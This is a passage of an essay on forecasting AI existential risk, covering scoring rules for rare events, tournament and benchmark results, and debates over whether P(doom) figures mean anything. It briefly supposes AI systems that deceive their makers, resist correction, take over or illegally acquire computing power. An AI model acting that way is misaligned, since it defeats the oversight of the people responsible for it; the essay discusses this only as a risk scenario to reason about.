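When few rare events have happened, the forecaster who gave the lower probabilities looks better, whether or not those probabilities were right. Suppose 50 independent events each have a true probability of 1%. One forecaster says 1% every time and another says 0.1%. There is a 61% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster scores better despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Under the log score, a single event would erase the lead she builds over about 250 questions without one.

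Coelho found this bias in real data, using six models that forecast extreme losses on seven stock indices. Coelho compared the models over periods of 250 trading days with a standard statistical test. The ranking reversed over the remaining days in 18.4% of cases where the test significantly favoured the less cautious model, but in only 6.9% of cases where it favoured the more cautious one.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite bias. They argue that the log score penalizes underestimates so heavily that a forecaster who is unsure of the probability should report the high end of her range. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, a proper score rewards reporting the mean of the range. If she thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right, she should report about 0.5%. That is far above the 0.1% that many people would see as the middle, but it isn't inflated, because it is the right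 number to use for a single decision.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasters only by the disasters that happened can discredit even the most skilled. A pundit who predicts a financial crash every year will have predicted every crash, while a careful forecaster who gave each one a 10% chance will seem to have missed them all. To see the difference, we also have to count the years without a crash.

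### Whether skill carries over

We can test someone's forecasts of rare events if we have enough questions. It is harder to know whether the results would help us judge their forecasts about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who says, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because predicting elections is too different from predicting aliens.

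Existing forecasting records don't cover rare events very well. The statistician Nassim Taleb argues in *The Black Swan* and later work that ordinary forecasting methods fail for extreme events, and he and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that forecasting tournaments were never meant to estimate the risk of catastrophes. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to short-range questions, and the organisers chose ones they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the groups it competed with. Tetlock and colleagues say that nobody had tested the programme's methods on very rare events. They expect the benefits to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, but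 don't know how quickly.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill extends to fairly rare events. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports on a study in which forecasters were less accurate when they had to use words or a few broad categories instead of exact probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman, one of the researchers, said the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. If forecasters had been choosing between 1% and 3% at random, rounding their answers should not have made them less accurate.

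Testing forecasters on a thousand questions about coups, bank failures, dam collapses and other rare events would be worthwhile. Earthquake researchers already do something similar by dividing a country into small squares and making a forecast for each one. If a person's 1% forecasts came true only once in 5,000 times, we would have reason to discount her 1% for AI extinction too. But she might have reached her AI estimate by a different route, such as a multi-step argument like Carlsmith's, and we would learn little from the test about whether that argument is sound.

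### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

The best available comparison of forecasters' short-range accuracy with their beliefs about catastrophe comes from the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

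Individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. One reason is that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk from AI, nuclear war or pandemics. But 38 questions are too few to measure skill well, which weakens this evidence. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 to distinguish reliably between skilled and lucky forecasters. Given enough questions, skill does appear to last. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe growing evidence that it is a stable trait.

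The four questions about AI abilities produced a clearer difference. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the result that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

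Multiplying the ratios in each row suggests that the results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The true ratio is probably much lower, because one misjudgement about the speed of AI progress would affect all four answers. Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

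### Forecasts of AI progress since 2024

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

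The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026.

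Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and many of them concern the same underlying trend, so the errors are closer to one big error than to a dozen separate ones.

A forecaster who was wrong about the speed of AI progress could still be right about the danger. But the expert panel thought a catastrophe was more likely if progress is rapid. If its members underestimate the chance of rapid progress, as the record suggests they might, then by their own reasoning their overall estimate of the risk is too low.

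### The AI models' record

The claim that AI models now match superforecasters rests on ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions come from data series such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 for the difference from superforecasters. The test therefore found no clear gap between them, but this does not show that they are equally good.

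The superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, so the institute relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer AI systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. It adds that AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it had been given.

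Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether anyone had improved on market prices. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 did worse than the market price they were given and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This makes both look less impressive, though matching a market is still useful. There is no trustworthy market price for human extinction.

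By November, according to Alexander, AI systems equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, including in the Metaculus Cup, a separate forecasting competition. The evidence on extreme outcomes is less encouraging. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models on quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, such as cases in an epidemic. More capable models made worse forecasts because they extended the growth too far and set the upper end of their range too high. This happened with simulated epidemics and with real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation.

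When the researchers scored the same forecasts only on whether the quantity would pass a single conventional threshold, the more capable models looked better. ForecastBench's yes-or-no questions could miss the same weakness, so parity on them is a poor guide to how well models estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The institute planned to add questions about ranges of outcomes in autumn 2026.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

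For its later dates, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide skilled forecasters into two teams and pay each person according to how close her answer is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, her best strategy is to look for the truth herself.

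Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can also encourage laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could do serious research and all say 500 million, but they would also win if they did none and all said zero. Their solution is to include at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious, and to assume that everyone who researches the question carefully will reach the same answer.

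This method has other weaknesses too. A forecaster who thinks the other team is biased has a reason to copy the bias. If she alone has read an important article, she has a reason to ignore it, though large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers may need to keep the teams anonymous.

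To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, rewarding people for matching the panel worked slightly less well than rewarding them for accuracy.

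This was an easier case than forecasting 2100. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, the participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel of superforecasters, not each other's. The panel's members were competing for prizes based on real outcomes they would learn within weeks, so their answers had a link to the truth that forecasts of extinction lack.

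Karger and colleagues also used the method to estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters reached similar answers, which the researchers think have held up well. But the method rewards forecasters for agreeing, so agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right.

Careful research does not seem to lead forecasters to one answer about AI risk. The sceptics and the concerned group spent weeks on the same question in 2023 and still disagreed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the 2022 tournament's published medians give future participants an easy number to copy, so later estimates could converge without new evidence. In that tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risks. It found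 no such pattern for accuracy on real outcomes, so predicting other forecasters may be a different skill from predicting events.

### Finding questions with earlier answers

Another way to avoid waiting until 2100 is to look for earlier events that should change people's estimates. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what might happen on the way to human extinction from AI, or to avoiding it. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how high they would put the extinction risk if it did or didn't happen.

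The value of a question depends on how much its answer is expected to move the estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 2%. She gives one event a 50% chance of happening, and would raise her estimate to 3% if it happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't, an average change of 1 percentage point. A second event would raise her estimate to 50%, but she gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance. If it doesn't happen, she should lower her estimate only to about 1.95%, so the average change is about 0.1 points, making the question about the second event roughly a tenth as informative as the first.

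McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). One of their best was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something like freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keeping 5% of voters out of a national election. It scored 3.55% on a scale where 100% is the most informative a question could be. A popular question about whether AI would match human intelligence scored 0.14%.

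Only eight forecasters took part, and they made difficult judgements quickly. Nobody knows yet whether they would change their minds as they said they would, a doubt that the biorisk surveys also raised. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, from 2030 onward, whether the forecasters update as they predicted. That would test whether their beliefs are consistent, but not whether the updates are the right size. Someone could raise her estimate from 1% to 5%, as she predicted, when the evidence justified 2% or 20%.

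Researchers can use computer simulations to check the size of such updates. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times. If a forecaster says that a new alliance raises the chance of a city's destruction from 1% to 5%, they can run the game a few thousand times with and without the alliance and count how often the city is destroyed. The main uncertainty is how far skill at forecasting a game with rules that somebody wrote carries over to the real world.

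## The objection that AI risk numbers are made up

People who call the probability of an AI catastrophe "made up" mean different things. Some think an event that can happen only once has no probability. Others accept such probabilities but think nobody has a sound basis for one about AI. Still others are mainly worried about politics, and argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a number it can't justify. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who argued that no scoring rule can expose a forecaster who overestimates rare events, accept probabilities for unique events in principle, but object to the ones for AI extinction and to governments using them.

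### Probabilities for events that happen once

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, each argued that single events can have probabilities. They treated a probability as the price at which a person would buy or sell a bet, as in the earlier example of the rain tickets. If a woman's credence that a new bridge will open this year is 0.3, and her credence that it won't is 0.8, she will pay $110 for two tickets, one on each outcome, that together return $100 whatever happens. If her credences were 0.3 and 0.5, a trader could buy both tickets from her for $80 and collect $100. She avoids a sure loss only if her credences add up to 1.

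This argument doesn't need a long series of bridges. We can derive the other rules of probability from similar bets. Philosophers call a person coherent if her credences obey all of these rules, and a coherent person can't be certain to lose money by betting at her own prices.

Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, objects that such arguments apply only to ideally rational agents, while real people are not rational. But people also make mistakes in arithmetic, and they still have reason to check their sums. A better objection is that the argument assumes she must name one price at which she would either buy or sell. If she would pay at most $10 for a ticket on the bridge opening and sell it for no less than $40, she can avoid a sure loss without having one precise credence. This is the idea behind imprecise probabilities.

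Coherence also doesn't help in choosing between numbers, since a person can coherently assign a probability of either 0.1% or 50% to an AI catastrophe. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that a credence about a single event can have a clear meaning, but judging which number is closer to the truth requires something more.

### Alexander's practical defence

The blogger Scott Alexander defends these numbers mainly by arguing that without them, people lose a way to distinguish between very different chances. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024), he imagines experts who conclude that people are very unlikely to land on Mars before 2050. The experts would say the same of a trip to Pluto by then, or to the Andromeda galaxy, which would require breaking the known laws of physics. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, but the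 word "unlikely" covers both.

Many people think that giving a percentage for something as uncertain as AI implies knowledge that nobody has. Alexander replies with an example of three coins. The first is fair. The second is biased, but we don't know which way. The third may not be a coin but some other process with two possible results, which someone has labelled heads and tails without telling us which is which. The probability of heads is 50% for all three, although we know a great deal about the first and almost nothing about the third. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask.

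Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a philosophy podcast, answered him in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (Masrani and Chugg, 2024). They think it is "insane" for 50% to mean both that two outcomes are equally likely and that the speaker has no idea. Alexander is right that the difference doesn't matter for a single bet, but it does matter once there is something to learn. If the biased coin favours one side 90% of the time, but we don't know which side, then after one head the chance of another is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, while for the fair coin it is still 50%. A forecaster can tell us which kind of 50% she means by saying how much particular evidence would change her estimate, but people who announce a P(doom) seldom do.

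Alexander also says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. He thinks we find that absurd because we do know things. Most technologies don't destroy the world, but AI seems more likely to do so than a new kind of nutcracker. However, a person who knew nothing would have as much reason to give a 50% probability to AI being the thing that finally kills everyone as to nuclear war or an engineered disease. Only one of the three can be that thing, so their probabilities can't add up to 150%. Ignorance alone doesn't lead to any particular number, so any estimate has to be based on what we know.

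Alexander has a stronger example in Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. If they give a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader who relies on that number will do better over many such decisions than one who picks numbers at random or always adds five points. Alexander says a critic who refuses to call the number a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. His own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%. But the trader trusts the 17% because Samotsvety has a good record on similar questions, and no forecaster has a record on human extinction.

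Masrani thinks that even a good record is evidence only about the forecaster. In 2019 Alexander gave 37 predictions an 80% chance of being right, and 31 were. We now know we can trust him when he says he is 80% sure, but according to Masrani we could have learned this by testing him with a pub quiz book. This seems too strong, since some people are good at history quizzes and bad at predicting elections. But his comparison does show how little the record covers. Alexander graded 109 predictions that year, with confidence ranging from 50% to 95%, so they provide almost no evidence about how he handles a chance of 1 in 1,000.

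### Forecasting what nobody knows yet

Masrani and Chugg follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who had a more general reason to doubt forecasts of this kind. As Masrani presents it in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, the argument is that the course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

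The middle step rests on logic, because anyone who could work out next year's discovery today would already have made it. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* uses this point against AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, and concludes that any attempt to describe a technology's path is prophecy, however much mathematics it contains. Masrani accepts probabilities for comets and volcanic eruptions, which will happen whether or not we learn anything more. He puts forecasts about superintelligent AI in the same group as Thomas Malthus's prediction of mass starvation, which failed because people found better ways to grow food.

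Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that astronomers and climate scientists make successful long-range predictions, so we have to ask which kind of prediction a given argument needs. Popper's point works best against very specific forecasts and forecasts of things nobody has thought of. Someone in the year 1200 could not have assigned any probability to the internet, because she had no concept of it. People have already thought of AI takeover. We can also often predict that someone will make a discovery without knowing what it will be, as a teacher can be 90% sure that her class will solve a puzzle she hasn't solved herself.

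The record supports a weaker version of Popper's argument. The growth of knowledge is clearly hard to predict, since forecasters expected AI to take much longer than it did to solve a famous mathematical problem. But AI experts beat superforecasters on all four of the 2022 tournament's questions about AI abilities, which suggests that some people can predict it better than others. Popper's argument also doesn't support optimism, because whether researchers will learn to control very capable AI depends on future knowledge too.

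Masrani says that writers such as Alexander changed his mind about ignoring AI risk. He says that spending time and money on the problem is the decision that best survives criticism. He thinks we should make decisions this way, by inventing options and looking for what is wrong with them, instead of multiplying probabilities by values.

Alexander and Masrani disagree about an imaginary president who hears that a flying saucer will land within a day. Alexander says that a president who puts the military on alert, but not the banana plantations, must think the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani says the president simply rejects the banana plan because it won't accomplish anything. But that reason seems to contain the judgement about likelihood that Masrani wants to do without.

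Masrani is more persuasive about what happens when people exchange numbers without reasons. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord starts from the view of AI experts that there is about a one in two chance of AI outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that the chance is 0.00001%. A heckler then claims even greater expertise and a probability a thousand times higher than Ord's. The heckler's figure would be 50,000%, which can't be a probability, but Masrani's figure can't be ruled out that way. It took evidence to rule it out, as AI has since improved so much that 0.00001% is no longer a serious answer. It is difficult to find evidence that could rule out an estimate of extinction risk in the same way.

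### Whether the AI numbers have a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic of a probability. She can count similar past events, derive the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. They argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

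Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases vary in how much they help with estimating a probability. A coin's earlier tosses are an excellent guide to its next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough to run a business. Political events are harder to forecast. In 2015 a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

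A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is smashing busts of Napoleon to find a jewel hidden in one of them, and only a few are left. Nobody understands AI development that well. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they got the date right, we would not know whether people could control it.

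That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. The written explanations were mostly informal speculation. In one scenario, AI cools the planet because computers run better in the cold, and accidentally kills everyone. Some forecasters found it reassuring that AI might look for resources in space instead of on Earth.

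Estimates made without a reference class or a theory aren't necessarily arbitrary. A judge deciding whether a witness is lying usually has neither, and some judges are better at it than others. But we find out which judges are better when new evidence turns up, and that rarely happens with AI risk estimates.

### Reasons to expect estimates that are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the errors are probably mostly overestimates. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief easily leads to thinking it could change the world for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor say a high P(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, so people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting.

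This kind of selection can raise the average estimate in a survey of specialists even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 10% of computer scientists put the risk at 30% and the rest put it at 1%, for an average of 3.9%. If the more worried group are five times as likely to take a job in AI safety, they will make up 36% of the people in that field, and the average there will be 11.4%, almost three times as high. Selection this strong would explain a good part of the gap between experts and others, but not the differences of a thousandfold or more between some individuals.

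People can also reach high numbers by trying to be modest. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes but has to estimate the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his guess about 700 times too high. We know that the population of Tanzania must be less than the population of the world, which limits how wrong a guess can be, but we have no similar limit to stop a guess at a small probability from being thousands of times too high or too low.

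Other biases could make the estimates too low. titotal mentions that people tend to expect the future to resemble the present and to avoid information that would frighten them. People who think AI is extremely dangerous may also refuse to work on it, and would then be missing from surveys of AI researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that there are reasons for underestimates. They find these less persuasive, but they set them aside because people use the high estimates to argue for restrictions. That may be fair in a policy debate, but it is a poor way to find out whether the estimates are too high.

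### Evidence that fits rival theories

In 2026 a critic who accepts Bayesian reasoning argued that the problem is more fundamental than bias, because even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could not overcome it. The critic calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same value on the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical, because each new observation of an orbit narrows everyone's estimate. The critic argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because rival theories differ on what causes what and fit the present evidence equally well.

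Suppose that on one theory, advanced AI systems will learn to deceive their makers and then take over, which makes a catastrophe 40% likely. On another, companies, courts and governments will correct problems as they appear, which makes it 1% likely. Both theories predicted equally well that AI would improve quickly and that no takeover would have happened by now, so this evidence doesn't favour either one. Someone who starts out 80% confident in the first theory will put the risk at 32%, someone who starts out 10% confident in it will put it at 5%, and more years of the same evidence will not bring their estimates closer. Even evidence that favoured the second theory by 3 to 1 would leave them at 23% and 2.4%.

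People can't easily agree on starting points either. A common rule is to favour simple theories, but which theory looks simple depends on the concepts a person begins with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, answered with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. These comparisons make different outcomes seem natural. New evidence can even push people who start from different comparisons further apart. If an AI system discovers thousands of flaws in widely used software, one person sees a dangerous weapon and another a chance to repair the software.

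The critic has a separate objection to forecasts of existential catastrophe, a term that includes any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No observation can confirm that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. Forecasters therefore have to choose their own tests for permanence, and may give probabilities for different events. This is a good reason to prefer questions that don't depend on permanence, such as whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050.

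One reply gave the counterexample of a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. It would be absurd for them to call the chance of extinction unknowable just because nothing like it has happened before, since they know enough physics to work out what will follow. The critic agreed, but said that the inhabitants understand the mechanism behind the event, while people who disagree about AI are disagreeing about the mechanism.

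The person who brought up the meteor also argued that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics contain plenty of evidence about AI, and that a patient enough reasoner could use them to settle the question. The critic answered that if no evidence distinguishes between theories, more thinking can't produce it.

The meteor does show that a lack of precedent is not the real obstacle. The mathematics assumes that the evidence on AI is as uninformative as the critic says, but that is a factual question. Theories of AI risk do differ in some of their predictions about the near future, such as how often AI systems will resist correction. The 2023 discussions between sceptics and worriers suggest that these differences are real but small, since the answer to even one of the best questions the participants found would barely have narrowed the gap between them. The critic proposes a remedy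 similar to the participants', in which people with rival theories agree in advance on warning signs, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and on which way each sign would move their estimates.

### Whether governments should act on the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This political argument applies even if the probabilities are correct. A government that bans companies from releasing their AI models openly takes something away from people who would have benefited, so it must be able to tell them why. Narayanan and Kapoor think the ban is not legitimate if the government's only reason is that forecasters put the risk at 3%, and the forecasters can't explain that figure.

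They add that officials often misread such numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. Taking the numbers more seriously, by using them in a cost-benefit analysis, can be just as misleading. A 1% chance of killing 800 million people means 8 million expected deaths, which would justify drastic measures, while a 0.01% chance means 80,000. If nobody can tell the two probabilities apart, the analysis can support almost any policy.

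In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk. He still makes this kind of calculation, noting that if mathematicians could lower the risk by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is correct, but he gives no reason to think that mathematicians could lower the risk by 0.1% rather than by a thousandth of that.

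Total risk is also the wrong quantity for many decisions. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took precautions, but expects precautions that will cut the risk to 5%. Another thinks the risk is 5% whatever anyone does. Both report a P(doom) of 5%. But if a government dropped its precautions because that number was low, the first forecaster would expect the risk to rise tenfold. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, and very few published figures show this.

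Forecasters who disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who avoid numbers still make the judgements behind them. A staff member at the forecasting website Metaculus noted that the two men describe the risk with words such as "negligible", which different people will understand very differently. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, one magazine wrote that an invasion probably would not happen, and President Biden called it a distinct possibility. Both statements were hard to interpret. Over the same period, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion.

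The same reply describes how numbers can make a disagreement easier to investigate. A sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, and a worrier puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and says it would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. The worrier gives it an 80% chance and says it would raise his estimate to only 10.2%.

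The sceptic's figures are incoherent. If she sees a 1% chance of an attack and would put the risk at one in a thousand after one, her total must be at least one in 100,000, ten times the total she claims to believe. To be consistent, she has to raise her original estimate, lower her probability of an attack, or lower her estimate of the risk after one. Nobody could have found this mistake if she had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would worry her.

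Critics also say that Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts undercut their confidence, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is low. Yet they call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and think that restrictions would probably increase the danger. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Readers responded that a government should also ask whether those policies are enough if the risk is high. If a spaceship landed tomorrow, officials would have no reference class or theory for estimating the danger, but most people would still want them to keep the visitors away from the public until officials knew more.

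Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the side that wants to use the power of the state carries the heavier burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for laws that restrict what people may do with their own property, but it less clearly favours AI companies, whose products could harm people who never agreed to the risk. A company that plans to build a nuclear reactor has to show that it is safe, and its neighbours don't have to prove that it will melt down. If the company could not estimate the risk at all, it would not get a licence. The dispute is therefore partly about how far to trust the numbers and partly about who should have to justify themselves when no good number exists.

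### The dispute of September 2026

These arguments reached a much wider public on 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that day and warned that AI could kill everyone. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that it could and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, but some reports changed the date to 2030. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's figure with Coxon's remark that AI developers believe it could happen "by the end of the decade". *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column in The Irish Times, put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at almost 90%. If Hubinger had said exactly 10% and the risk were the same every year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4%. It is probably lower on his view, because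 he also said that current risks are low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

Most of the criticism that followed was about whether he should have given a number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when a senior safety researcher says 10%, most people assume he is reporting an expert estimate. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID-19 could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but nobody has anything comparable for AI extinction. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and thinks researchers should warn people about them without giving a percentage.

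Omitting the number would avoid a false impression of precision, but it would also make the warning less informative. A researcher who says that AI might kill everyone could mean 0.01% or 60%, and readers would have to guess which. Hubinger's figure gave readers a rough idea of his view, but not his reasons for it. Gold's complaint would be much weaker if Hubinger had published those reasons with the figure.

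The software engineer Bryan Cantrill thought the statement irresponsible for a different reason. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) recalls how he and some fellow students once burst into a busy computer room and announced that a virus was spreading. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran, and the students could not calm anyone down. The story is a good warning about how fear spreads, but Cantrill and his friends knew that their alarm was false, whereas Hubinger apparently believes what he said.

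Other critics doubt that AI companies are sincere about the danger. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who accuses the companies of "doom trolling", or scaring the public to make their products seem powerful. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues really are frightened. Wright sees some truth in Newport's charge, since a company can use the danger to argue that it should be the one to build the technology. That motive would be a reason to give the company's estimates less weight, but it would not show whether they are too high. It is also hard to attribute to Coxon, who gave up his job.

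Wright also reports that Hubinger once put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 80%. The older figure had no ten-year limit and covered more than extinction, so he could hold both views at once.

Several prominent people give numbers while saying they are unreliable. According to Scribner, Geoffrey Hinton put the risk at 10% to 20% in August and said that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". The AI researcher Yann LeCun also calls all such estimates wild guesses, but says that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. That comparison is itself a judgement about probability. If LeCun thought a nuclear holocaust had a 4% chance, he would have to put the AI risk well below 4%. People who reject the numbers often still rank the risks, and a ranking may be enough to decide which danger to work on first.

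Harford is less interested in whether the numbers are right than in what people use them for. Some predictions are small talk, some are bids for attention, and others serve the person who makes them. When King Louis XI of France was planning to execute his astrologer, he asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer survived by saying that he would die three days before the king.

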